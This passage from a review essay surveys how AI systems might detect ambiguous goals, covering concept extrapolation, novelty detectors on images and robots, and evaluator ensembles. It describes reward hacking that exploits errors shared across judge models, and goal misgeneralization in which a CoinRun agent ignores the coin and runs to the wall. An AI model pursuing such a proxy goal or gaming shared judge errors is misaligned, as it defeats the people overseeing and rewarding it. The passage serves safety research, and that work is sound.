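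The learner's queries also have to target the right ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has settled on brightness and queries its user only to locate the boundary. It shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user doesn't know what the classifier is testing and labels them all "not tanks", so the classifier concludes that a tank picture has to be very bright. Its queries covered only borderline cases of brightness, when it should have detected that brightness and the presence of tanks both fit its training data.

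### Generating the rival goals

Neural networks normally learn one rule, so detecting ambiguity requires a way to generate alternatives. Stuart Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. The system first generates several possible extensions, then chooses among them, perhaps by asking a person.

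Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, built a test of the first stage and describes it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*. The training pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". A network trained on them could be learning to recognize expressions or to read the words. The network also gets unlabelled pictures, some of which have a face and word that don't match, but it isn't told which. It has to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words. When 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, the company's best method scored 92.5%, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%.

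After that, a person only has to label one mismatched picture. That label shows which of the two goals was intended, and so determines the labels for all the other mismatched pictures. If a detector had flagged the same picture only for being out of distribution, the person's label would have applied to that picture alone. This is probably the best argument for detecting ambiguity instead of novelty when people's time is scarce.

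An earlier method, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), has the same two stages. It trains a network with several outputs, each of which must label the training data correctly while disagreeing with the others on unlabelled data. It then uses a few new labels to pick one output. According to Aligned AI, the method works best when about half the unlabelled pictures are mismatched. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) also learns several concepts that fit the training data but differ on some of the unlabelled inputs. It focuses on cases like the tanks, where the misleading feature matches the label in every training example, so the training data cannot show which rule is right.

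These methods rely heavily on the unlabelled data. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of either zero would separate the pictures just as well, so there are hundreds of features and hundreds of possible rules. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes those the two features worth considering. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. If no unlabelled burrito is poisoned, the system has no data that would lead it to produce a rule about poison. Aligned AI hopes eventually to generate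 the alternative rules from a single picture, or even from one that the system only predicts.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic that the intended goal would be among the candidates. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that fits best is to produce more such videos, but he thinks an AI with a good world model would not find it much harder to come up with the goal of making actual people happy. That goal fits the videos far better than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. Choosing between the candidates may be unnecessary if one plan satisfies them all. For example, a game-playing agent that has only ever found a coin at the right-hand end of a level can satisfy both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching that end by picking up the coin on its way there.

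### Whether a capable learner needs the help

Paul Christiano thinks a good learner would develop most of this conservatism by itself. In an exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, people show an AI some burritos and hope it extends the concept as they intended, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, "burrito" means whatever a certain judge would accept given enough time, where the judge is a process people can run. The AI gets a reward when the judge accepts what it makes. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI can learn it and earn a high reward by making only definite burritos, without anyone having to build in conservatism.

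Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from a few burritos seemed much simpler than building such a judge. An ideal judge would have to account for every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that would recognize poisons its builders had never heard of and that the AI could not tamper with.

Christiano agreed that the judge would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful, but he thought it more likely that it only has to be modestly more powerful than the AI. People could check 1% of burritos at random, and the judge could use 50 times as much computing on each of those as the AI used to make it. On average, this would add only half as much computing as the AI itself uses. He was not certain that a modestly more powerful judge would be enough, and he called this the biggest open problem for his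 approach.

Christiano's argument is convincing about incentives. An AI that loses reward for doubtful burritos has a good reason to avoid them, and a capable one may recognize doubtful cases better than any method people could design. But the incentive works only for poisons that affect the judge's verdict, so Yudkowsky's worry about unknown poisons applies to the judge just as the worry about missing rules applies to KWIK. Random checks also allow some mistakes while the AI is learning, which KWIK is designed to prevent.

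The same disagreement came up under Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions. One commenter argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new picture, so the question is whether it is motivated to ask. Someone replied that we can't assume this motivation in a system that is still learning what a "user" is or what a user wants. The first commenter agreed, but thought that easier inferences could guide harder ones if people thought carefully about how the process starts.

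### A poison that no rule mentions

If no rule on the list mentions poison, they all accept a poisoned burrito, so the learner does not ask. In the number game, suppose the person would reject 11 for a reason unrelated to size or primes. Once the learner has heard that 7 is in, every remaining rule accepts 11, so the learner accepts it too.

The learner may never find out that its list lacks the right rule. It gets a verdict only when it asks, and it asks only when the rules disagree. Because the verdict is yes or no, at least one rule will match it. The list can therefore shrink to a single wrong rule, but it can never become empty, which would have shown that the right rule was missing. Taylor and colleagues say an ideal learner would notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and KWIK does not provide this ability.

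Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result about reward models and language models that act as judges, which developers use to score an AI's answers. Suppose J judges score the same answer, and judge j's score is q + c + u_j, where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share and u_j is judge j's own error. If q were lower and c higher by the same amount, every score would be the same. The scores alone therefore cannot reveal the shared error. If the errors are independent and the judges' own errors all have variance Var(u), then

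variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, so it does not depend on the shared error c. If c has a standard deviation of 2 points and each judge's own error has a standard deviation of 0.5, five judges will typically score within about half a point of their average, but that average will typically be wrong by about 2 points. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, averaging four judges reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would have.

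Disagreement is still useful for finding errors that the judges do not share. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same underlying network on the same data and found that they differed meaningfully in how they scored the same answers. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists several uses for such differences, including choosing which pairs of answers people should compare.

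Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested this last use. For each prompt, a language model writes 20 answers and every reward model in a group votes for the best one. If a share p_j of them vote for answer j, the disagreement is

−Σ p_j log p_j,

which is 0 if they are unanimous and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Prompts with high disagreement go to an "oracle", which compares two of the answers. For the rest, the reward models supply the comparison themselves. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this took 18,300 oracle comparisons and achieved a win rate of 44.4% on a test of instruction-following. The best competing method achieved the same win rate with 27,300.

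To check that disagreement was responsible, they sent the same share of prompts to the oracle at random. In three runs with a smaller model, random selection did worse on average at every number of comparisons. This is good evidence that disagreement can identify useful questions, although Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which choosing questions by disagreement did no better than random choice. The oracle was another reward model, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people's less consistent answers. When the reward models agree but are wrong, their mistake enters the training data unchecked.

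### Using novelty to find missing rules

A novelty score can flag a poisoned burrito without a rule about poison. If the inputs include a chemical measurement that was low for every familiar burrito, a burrito with a high reading is novel even if all the rules accept it. A system could therefore ask whenever the rules disagree or the score is high. This would catch some of the poisons that no rule mentions, but it would bring back the false alarms about harmless novelties such as mango.

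It may be better to use novelty to find new rules. Arbital proposes looking for things that the positive examples have in common but the learned concept leaves out. The system could generate random instances of its concept and check whether anything distinguishes them from the real examples. If its burrito rule ignores ricin, some generated burritos may contain it, while none of the real ones do. The system can then add a rule that excludes ricin and ask whether ricin matters. It would also ask about mango, but it need not ask again once a person has said that mango is fine. A plain novelty score keeps flagging mango until somebody retrains the detector or changes what it measures.

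This works well if each unfamiliar burrito is odd in only one respect, because 20 questions are then enough to find out which of 20 features matter. But if a burrito is odd in ten respects and the person says no, the learner can't tell which of the ten was the reason. A learner that has to be certain could end up asking about every set of ten features out of the 20, which is 184,756 questions. Li, Littman and Walsh note that the number of questions can grow exponentially for rules of this kind.

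A person could make most of those questions unnecessary by giving a reason, such as "because of the ricin", but only if they know that ricin is poisonous. And if a poison leaves every measured feature within its usual range, the novelty score stays low and the system gets no sign that a rule is missing.

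## Whether detectors respond to differences that matter

A novelty score is worth adding to a list of rules if it rises more for poison than for mango or purple light. Most of the evidence on this comes from photographs. Researchers change what a picture shows, for instance by using a new kind of object, separately from how it is shown, and compare how strongly detectors respond to each change.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, made an early comparison using 345 object classes, each with both photographs and drawings. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes and tested four detectors. Photographs of the other classes were hardest to detect, with AUROCs from 53.6% to 75.1%. AUROCs were 59.5% to 84.5% for sketches of the training classes and 67.4% to 96.9% for quick doodles of them. All four detectors responded more to a familiar object in an unfamiliar style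 than to an unfamiliar object in a familiar style, although the gap was small for the plain confidence score.

### Sketches of familiar things

Pictures of new classes often come from a different source than the training pictures, and a detector may respond to the source. *COOkeD* points out that test collections are easier to detect when they differ in appearance as well as in subject. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD in 2023 to avoid this. They drew on the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, and left out ambiguous classes. Violas, for example, are hard to tell from violins in a photograph, and nearly every picture of an Aqualung also shows a scuba diver, which is a training class. Choosing the classes by hand took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled pictures took six.

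The result has 31,807 photographs in 637 new classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. These are average AUROCs for six of the detectors:

| Detector | Familiar photographs against new classes from another source | Familiar photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Cosine score | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
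| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

(The cosine score uses the angle between an input's features and those that represent each class. ASH-B discards most of a network's activations before computing a score, and ViM combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far the features stray from their usual directions.)

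On ImageNet-OOD, the best detector beat plain confidence by only 0.9 points. ASH-B beat confidence by 5.5 points when the new classes came from another source, but did slightly worse than confidence on ImageNet-OOD. Much of its apparent ability to find new objects therefore probably came from differences in how people had collected the pictures. Another detector, which uses the classifier's largest raw output, beat confidence by 0.7 points. It did so by giving lower novelty scores to familiar photographs that the network had mislabelled, not by ranking the new classes better. Someone worried about errors would want those photographs to get higher scores.

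In the last column the sketches count as familiar, so a detector that ignored style would score well above 50%, but all nine detectors scored below 50%. Given a random sketch of a known object and a random photograph of an unknown one, the nearest-neighbour detector ranks the sketch as more novel about 74% of the time.

That is less damaging if the network can't recognize the sketches, because flagging them is then useful. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that counted a picture as familiar only if the network labelled it correctly. The confidence detector rose from 46.4% to 76.8%, so the network had mislabelled many of the sketches that this detector scored as highly novel. The nearest-neighbour detector rose only to 47.2%, still no better than guessing.

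Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give another reason to flag changes of appearance. A self-driving car trained in daylight may know every kind of object it meets at night and still recognize them less well. The paper also found that how well a score detects a change depends on the kind of change. A score based on the largest raw output detected artistic renditions of known classes with an AUROC of 86.7%, but blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs with 67.9%. New classes fell in between, at 80.3% for an easy set and 75.1% for a hard one.

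Sketches and paintings might be further from the training photographs than photographs of new objects are. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues grouped artistic renditions and new-class photographs by their distance from ImageNet, which they measured with a separate network trained without labels on other pictures. At similar distances, three recent detectors still responded more to the renditions. This is better evidence than the sketch rankings, although it depends on how the separate network measures distance.

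One of their examples is a photograph of an ostrich, which a network recognizes with almost 100% confidence. Confidence and three recent detectors all rank it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures. After the researchers zoom in, confidence is still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of the new-class pictures. But the energy score,

s(x) = −log Σ_c exp f_c(x),

where f_c(x) is the network's raw output for class c, now ranks the ostrich as more familiar than only 83.7% of them. For ViM and a third detector, ReAct, the figure drops to about 61%. It's only one picture, but nothing about the bird or the network's answer had changed.

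Some of this sensitivity does not come from training. Seven detectors were tested on five networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing and so give no basis for calling any picture familiar. The detectors scored about 50% on new classes, as they should, but they consistently ranked blurred pictures as more novel than normal ones and noisy pictures as less novel. A detector's response to blur may therefore partly reflect how the network is built.

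### Changing subject and style by degrees

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare deciding whether a picture is OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains someone can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They measured how far each picture was from the training pictures in subject and in style, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

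They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same format. They used text to learn how to split CLIP's representation into a subject half and a style half, then applied the split to images. The split worked fairly well, since the subject half alone identified ImageNet classes 67.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the whole representation and 7.3% for the style half. They then sorted 11.6 million photographs into eight levels of subject change and eight of style change, and tested eight detectors on a network trained on ImageNet. Because ordinary photographs vary little in style, they also generated pictures in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass.

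This table shows how many points AUROC typically gained or lost with each extra level of change:

| Detector | Subject, photographs | Style, photographs | Subject, generated pictures | Style, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

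AUROC rose by nearly 40% for most detectors between the smallest change of subject and the largest. GradNorm, which scores pictures by the gradients they produce in the network, was one of two exceptions. So most detectors respond to subject and will usually flag a sufficiently strange object. In photographs, changes of style had a smaller effect and made detection slightly harder.

But Long and colleagues counted all these photographs as OOD, so they did not measure false alarms about familiar subjects. Their photographs also contain very few cases that could cause such alarms. Only 724 of the 11.6 million combine the smallest level of subject change with any of the four largest levels of style change. The generated pictures fill that gap, and on them five of the eight detectors responded more as the style became stranger. The Mahalanobis distance responded about as much to style as to subject.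 (Some detectors also seemed to pick up on the fact that the pictures were generated.)

The two studies are therefore compatible. Most detectors respond to a large change of subject, and many also respond to a large change of style. Long and colleagues use CLIP to distinguish subject from style, and acknowledge that it does so imperfectly. A more serious problem for goals is that they build their measure of subject from the names of ImageNet classes, so a burrito with a pinch of ricin in it would count as hardly changed.

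### Familiar backgrounds without the bird

Nuisance features can also cause misses. If a familiar background is enough to make a picture score as familiar, a detector may accept one that has nothing else in common with the training data. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a picture as

x = t(z_rel, z_env),

where z_rel stands for the relevant features, such as a bird's beak and claws, z_env for features of the environment, such as water, and t for the process that turns them into pixels.

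The experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds of land or water. A network learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The correlation r is the share of waterbirds that appear on water, which equals the share of landbirds that appear on land. At r = 0.5 the background does not help predict the type of bird, and at r = 0.9 it matches the type in nine out of ten images.

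The detector, an energy score, then had to flag scenes of land and water with no bird in them, as well as unrelated pictures of other scenes and house numbers. With a threshold that accepts 950 of every 1,000 bird pictures, it also accepted these numbers of OOD pictures per 1,000:

| OOD pictures | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 599 | 742 | 744 |
| Unrelated pictures (average of three collections) | 192 | 374 | 513 |

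For birdless scenes, FPR95 rose from 59.89% to 74.39%, or 145 more misses per 1,000. These are averages of four runs, with a standard deviation of about 125 per 1,000, so chance could account for some of the rise. The increase for unrelated pictures is larger and clearer. Familiar backgrounds probably don't explain that increase, since those pictures don't share the backgrounds, which suggests that a strong correlation also leaves the network with less useful features in general.

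There is more direct evidence that the network relied on backgrounds. It labelled 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the birdless land scenes as landbirds.

Ming and colleagues also proved that such a network can be as confident as one likes about a picture with no relevant features. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, v measures how watery the background is, and β how heavily the network relies on it. If nothing else in the picture favours either class, the network's probability for "waterbird" is

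1/(1 + e^(−2βv)).

With β = 1, a background with v = 2.3 gives 99% confidence. A network that used only the bird would give 50%, so a confidence score could flag the picture. The proof concerns confidence, so it doesn't show whether a distance score would detect the missing bird.

They tried several scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the Gram score, which checks whether a network's features vary together in the usual way. They also trained a network to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. About 83% of the grey-haired people in it were men. The OOD pictures were of bald men, who have no hair colour but share a feature that went with grey hair in training. The table shows how many OOD pictures each score accepted per 1,000, with r = 0.7 for the birds:

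| Score | Land and water without birds | Unrelated pictures, bird network | Bald men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 747 | 475 | 837 |
| Energy | 742 | 374 | 713 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 694 | 8 | 788 |
| Gram | 583 | 7 | 812 |

The two feature-based scores detected almost all the unrelated pictures. They also did better than the other scores on birdless scenes, but still missed more than half of them. On pictures of bald men, both did worse than the energy score. The network labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

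### Detectors designed to ignore nuisance features

By 2025, better features had largely solved the problem of birdless scenes. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained network's features without further training. With bird pictures whose backgrounds matched the birds 90% of the time, a plain nearest-neighbour score accepted 48 of every 1,000 birdless scenes, while a confidence score on the same features accepted 879. Training the network further on the bird pictures generally made detection worse, which fits the earlier argument that a network keeps the features that help with its task.

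Their own method, SPROD, tries to remove the influence of backgrounds in three steps:

1. Average the features of each class to get a typical example, called a prototype.
2. Assign every training picture to the nearest prototype, and make separate prototypes for the pictures that land in the wrong class. A waterbird on land, for instance, may land among the landbirds.
3. Reassign the pictures of each class to the nearest of its prototypes and recalculate the averages.

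The novelty score is then the distance to the nearest prototype. These are the numbers of OOD pictures that got through per 1,000:

| OOD pictures | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 48 | 47 |
| City and country scenes without the car | 425 | 190 |
| New animals in familiar surroundings | 799 | 701 |
| Things that often appear with an ImageNet object, without the object | 704 | 580 |
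| Bald men | 944 | 937 |

SPROD added almost nothing on the birds, where good features were enough, but it helped considerably with the cars. Neither method worked for bald men. Zohrabi and colleagues note that CelebA has many wrong labels, which may be part of the reason. Still, a picture of a bald man is a closer match to the poisoned burrito than a picture of an empty beach is, because nearly everything in it is familiar and the one difference that matters is small.

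SPROD needs class labels and a pretrained network, and it assumes that the pictures it misclassifies belong to groups with unusual nuisance features. An advantage is that nobody has to name the nuisance feature, but the training data must include some exceptions to the usual pattern. If every Soviet tank in the training pictures is in sunlight, SPROD has no cloudy Soviet tank to misclassify, so it can't separate tank type from brightness.

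Other methods require someone to specify more about what to ignore. In their review of this work, Zohrabi and colleagues describe BackMix, which puts objects on the backgrounds of other pictures during training, on the assumption that backgrounds do not matter. Another method splits a picture mathematically into two parts, treats one as style and the other as content, and mixes the styles of different pictures. A third reweights training examples to break the link between labels and known nuisance features. CoVer averages a network's confidence over copies of a picture corrupted with fog, blur and other effects. These choices are sensible for recognizing objects but could be wrong for a goal. For example, a detector that ignores backgrounds will not flag a burrito on a toilet floor, even though its location could matter to the goal.

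Methods based on CLIP get their prior knowledge from words: the user names the familiar classes, and the detector measures how well a picture matches those names. Some methods add unrelated words for comparison, or descriptions written by a language model. In published results on scenes without birds, four such methods accepted between 32 and 95 pictures per 1,000. The setup makes a large difference, though, and one of the four, MCM, accepted 59 per 1,000 in one evaluation and 257 in another. SPROD accepted 29 per 1,000 using CLIP's image features without class names as text.

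The class names indicate which features matter, since "waterbird" refers to the bird and not to a beach. This works well when people can describe the important difference in words and the picture shows it. The description "a burrito that is safe to eat" states the difference, but a photograph of a burrito containing ricin would match it as well as a photograph of a safe one.

Outlier exposure, which uses extra pictures instead of words, had almost perfect results on small tests, but Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary training on larger ones. Average AUROC for new classes was 84.1% with ordinary training, 80.8% with one collection of extra pictures, and 71.1% with another. They think the earlier success came largely from extra pictures that resembled the test pictures.

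Nuisance features still cause trouble in more recent tests. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes "full-spectrum" tests, in which altered pictures of familiar classes count as familiar. Its new method only matched most of its competitors on these tests, and ASH, a family of methods from 2022, did best. The large pretrained models that Barkley and colleagues tested in 2026 were much better at detecting new classes, but those results compare new classes with ordinary photographs of familiar ones, so they do not show how often the same detectors would flag a sketch of a familiar class.

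Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single score is the wrong kind of output. Suppose burritos under purple light and burritos full of glass both get a novelty score of 8. Replacing all the purple-lit burritos in a batch with glass-filled ones leaves the scores unchanged, so no rule that uses only the scores can detect the replacement. They prove more generally that whenever different inputs share a score, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

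They also tested whether classifiers could use detector scores to identify which of five collections an out-of-distribution picture came from. The collections included corrupted photographs, new classes and handwritten digits. Classifiers given only one detector's score were right 17% to 23% of the time, about the same as guessing. Combining the scores of ten detectors raised accuracy to 34%.

Their alternative adds different amounts of noise to a picture, lets an image generator remove it, and records several kinds of difference, such as changes in pixels, structure and texture. With this longer list of numbers, a classifier was right 62% of the time. The classifier needed labelled examples of each collection, but sorting the pictures into groups without labels still reached 48%. That is a substantial improvement, but the method needs much more computing per picture. Someone would also still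 have to decide which groups are acceptable, perhaps by checking a few pictures from each.

### From classes to goals

All these experiments use a class label in place of the intended goal. A picture counts as acceptable if it shows a familiar kind of object and unacceptable otherwise. The results on sketches apply to goals fairly well, because many changes that don't alter an object's class also don't make an outcome any less acceptable. These results are good evidence that a novelty boundary would produce many false alarms.

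The results on new classes are weaker evidence about misses. Belonging to a new class is only one way an outcome can be unacceptable, and some new classes are harmless, as with the quesadilla. The bald men are closer to the cases that matter, but a bald man isn't an unacceptable outcome, and one kind of missing feature can't represent every way a goal can go wrong.

A more direct test would replace class labels with people's judgments. One group would collect burritos they consider acceptable, and another would build a detector from those alone. A third would gather new burritos like those the system is likely to make, without telling the builders what might be wrong with them. A laboratory would test which of the new burritos are unsafe.

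Suppose the detector flags 5% of the acceptable new burritos. If it also flags 5% of the unacceptable ones, it does no better than flagging burritos at random. If it flags 99% of the unacceptable ones, and keeps doing so for many defects its builders had not thought of, the novelty boundary works for that kitchen. Testing with a single known poison would not be enough, because the builders could have included a sensor for it.

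The new burritos should also differ from the examples as much as they would in practice. If researchers made the harmful and harmless changes equally large in the detector's features, a Mahalanobis score could not distinguish them, as Balachandran's proof already implies. The score can work as a boundary only if harmful changes are usually larger than harmless ones, and tests with class labels do not measure whether they are.

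## Whether unfamiliar observations warn of unwanted outcomes when an agent acts

Researchers can let an agent finish acting and see whether the outcome was acceptable, so they don't need a class label as a proxy. They can also check whether the warning came in time, which tests with photographs don't measure.

### The coin that moved

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it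 randomly in new levels, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the right-hand end, still getting past the obstacles competently.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the agent's path τ. They define p_agt(τ) as the path's average probability across agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) as its average probability across policies that pursue none. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world where they could compute both, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal, and one that could no longer find its way had a 7% probability.

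"Get the coin" and "go right" both matched every training level, just as type and brightness both matched the tank pictures. To find out which rule the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but only someone who already suspects that the coin's position matters would think to do this.

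Early in a test level, little in the observations would raise a novelty score. The coin, the monsters and the ground are all familiar, and every layout is new anyway because a program generates the levels. Only the coin's place in the level has changed, and a coin takes up few pixels. A much more novel observation can come later, but only after the agent has run past the coin, when it stands at the far wall with no coin there. This never happened in training, because reaching the coin ended the level.

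### Asking a mentor

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The researchers trained the agent with the coin always at the far right, and a mentor with the coin in random places. For each method of deciding when to ask, the agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever the method's signal crossed its threshold, the mentor chose the action for that one step. Asking carried no penalty, so the researchers compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

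The first five measures scored how unsure the agent was about its next action. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent took. Two more used the raw network outputs behind those probabilities, and the fifth used the entropy of the distribution over actions. With any of these measures, the agent collected the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and there was no significant difference between the five.

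The agent's requests were poorly timed, however. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Moving the coin also hardly changed how often the agent was unsure. A threshold that flagged 20% of steps in the training levels flagged close to 20% in the test levels, and the same was true of other percentages.

Trinh and colleagues then tried scoring the novelty of observations with Deep SVDD, which learns to map training observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new one by its distance from the centre. They applied it to the raw screen images and to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. It barely beat the uncertainty measures on the raw images and did clearly better on the agent's features.

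But none of these methods beat asking at random. Asking with a fixed probability at every step worked significantly better than any of the uncertainty measures, and about as well as the observation scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect random asking works because many of the requests come early, when the mentor can still steer the agent to the coin. The score on the agent's features also led to requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the coin's appearance. The gain from asking therefore comes from having a mentor, and is not evidence that the signals detected the problem.

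Much better timing was possible. To show this, they trained two helpers on the test levels themselves, which no real detector could do, to decide at each step whether the agent or the mentor should act. Both did better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. These are the shares of steps on which they called the mentor:

| What the helper was given | Coin on screen | No coin on screen |
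|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper had learned to call the mentor when the coin appeared. The second called the mentor near ledges, where the coin often lay, whether or not a coin was in view. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which would explain why no score computed from that state could respond to it. The network that had learned features for cats and trucks but none for dogs had the same problem.

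The evidence for "at all" is indirect, because a helper may have information that it doesn't use. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's features would test this more directly. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence. This is still the closest test so far of a novelty boundary on a misgeneralized goal, and the boundary did no better than random timing.

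### Two candidate goals

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, tried to recover the intended goal instead of detecting unfamiliar levels. Their system used concept extrapolation to produce rival versions of the reward:

1. It learned from the training levels which situations brought a reward and which did not.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. It got no information about rewards there.
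3. It compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the coin.
5. The agent practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

They also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the question and maximized the average of the two candidates. Each agent then played 50,000 new levels:

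| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the reward that the person picked | 71.70% |

A simple success rate is misleading here because, as the first row shows, an agent can collect more than half of the coins just by bumping into them. The standard agent's extra 3.6 points may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters. The best agent scored 16.2 points higher than blind running, and in one level it turned back for a coin, while the standard agent left that coin behind and jumped against the wall.

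Some of that gain could come from practice, because Armstrong and colleagues did not give the standard agent an extra 100,000 steps in the new levels with its old goal. The method is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. Still, the person had to settle the question only once for all 50,000 levels, while Trinh and colleagues' mentor had to help again in each one. But the system had to spend time in levels with moved coins before it could ask, so this approach offers no protection if the first mistake is a disaster.

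### Robots in altered surroundings

There is more data on robots. Many robots now learn by imitation, and their policies, the networks that turn camera images into movements, often fail when something in the scene changes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, recorded both things that matter here, whether they had altered the set-up and whether the robot succeeded. They changed the sizes of blocks, for instance, or the position of a target. Their success rates for three simulated tasks imply roughly these numbers of runs:

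| Task | Familiar, succeeded | Familiar, failed | Altered, succeeded | Altered, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes | 89 | 11 | 171 | 129 |
| Stacking a block on a target | 120 | 80 | 216 | 384 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place | 60 | 90 | 44 | 106 |

Failure was more common in the altered set-ups for every task, so unfamiliarity is a warning sign, but a weak one. Over the three tasks, a perfect detector that flagged every altered run and no others would catch 619 of 800 failures (77%), but would also flag 431 of 700 successes (62%). These percentages depend on how many altered runs the researchers chose to include.

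In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) report a similar count for a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes written instructions as well as images. They altered 1,400 simulated runs in seven ways, and the robot still succeeded in 751 of them. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% when they rearranged the objects to 77.5% when they moved the camera.

Their detector used only the first image and the instruction. It flagged 1,184 of the altered runs, of which 51% failed, and passed 216, of which 21% failed. The alterations it missed were mostly harmless. This is about the best evidence in this literature for using novelty as a boundary. But a robot that stayed still whenever the detector flagged the scene would avoid 93% of these failures and lose 77% of the successes. The detector had also trained on examples of all seven alterations. Simply measuring distance from familiar examples distinguished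 altered from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 82%, compared with 95% for the trained detector.

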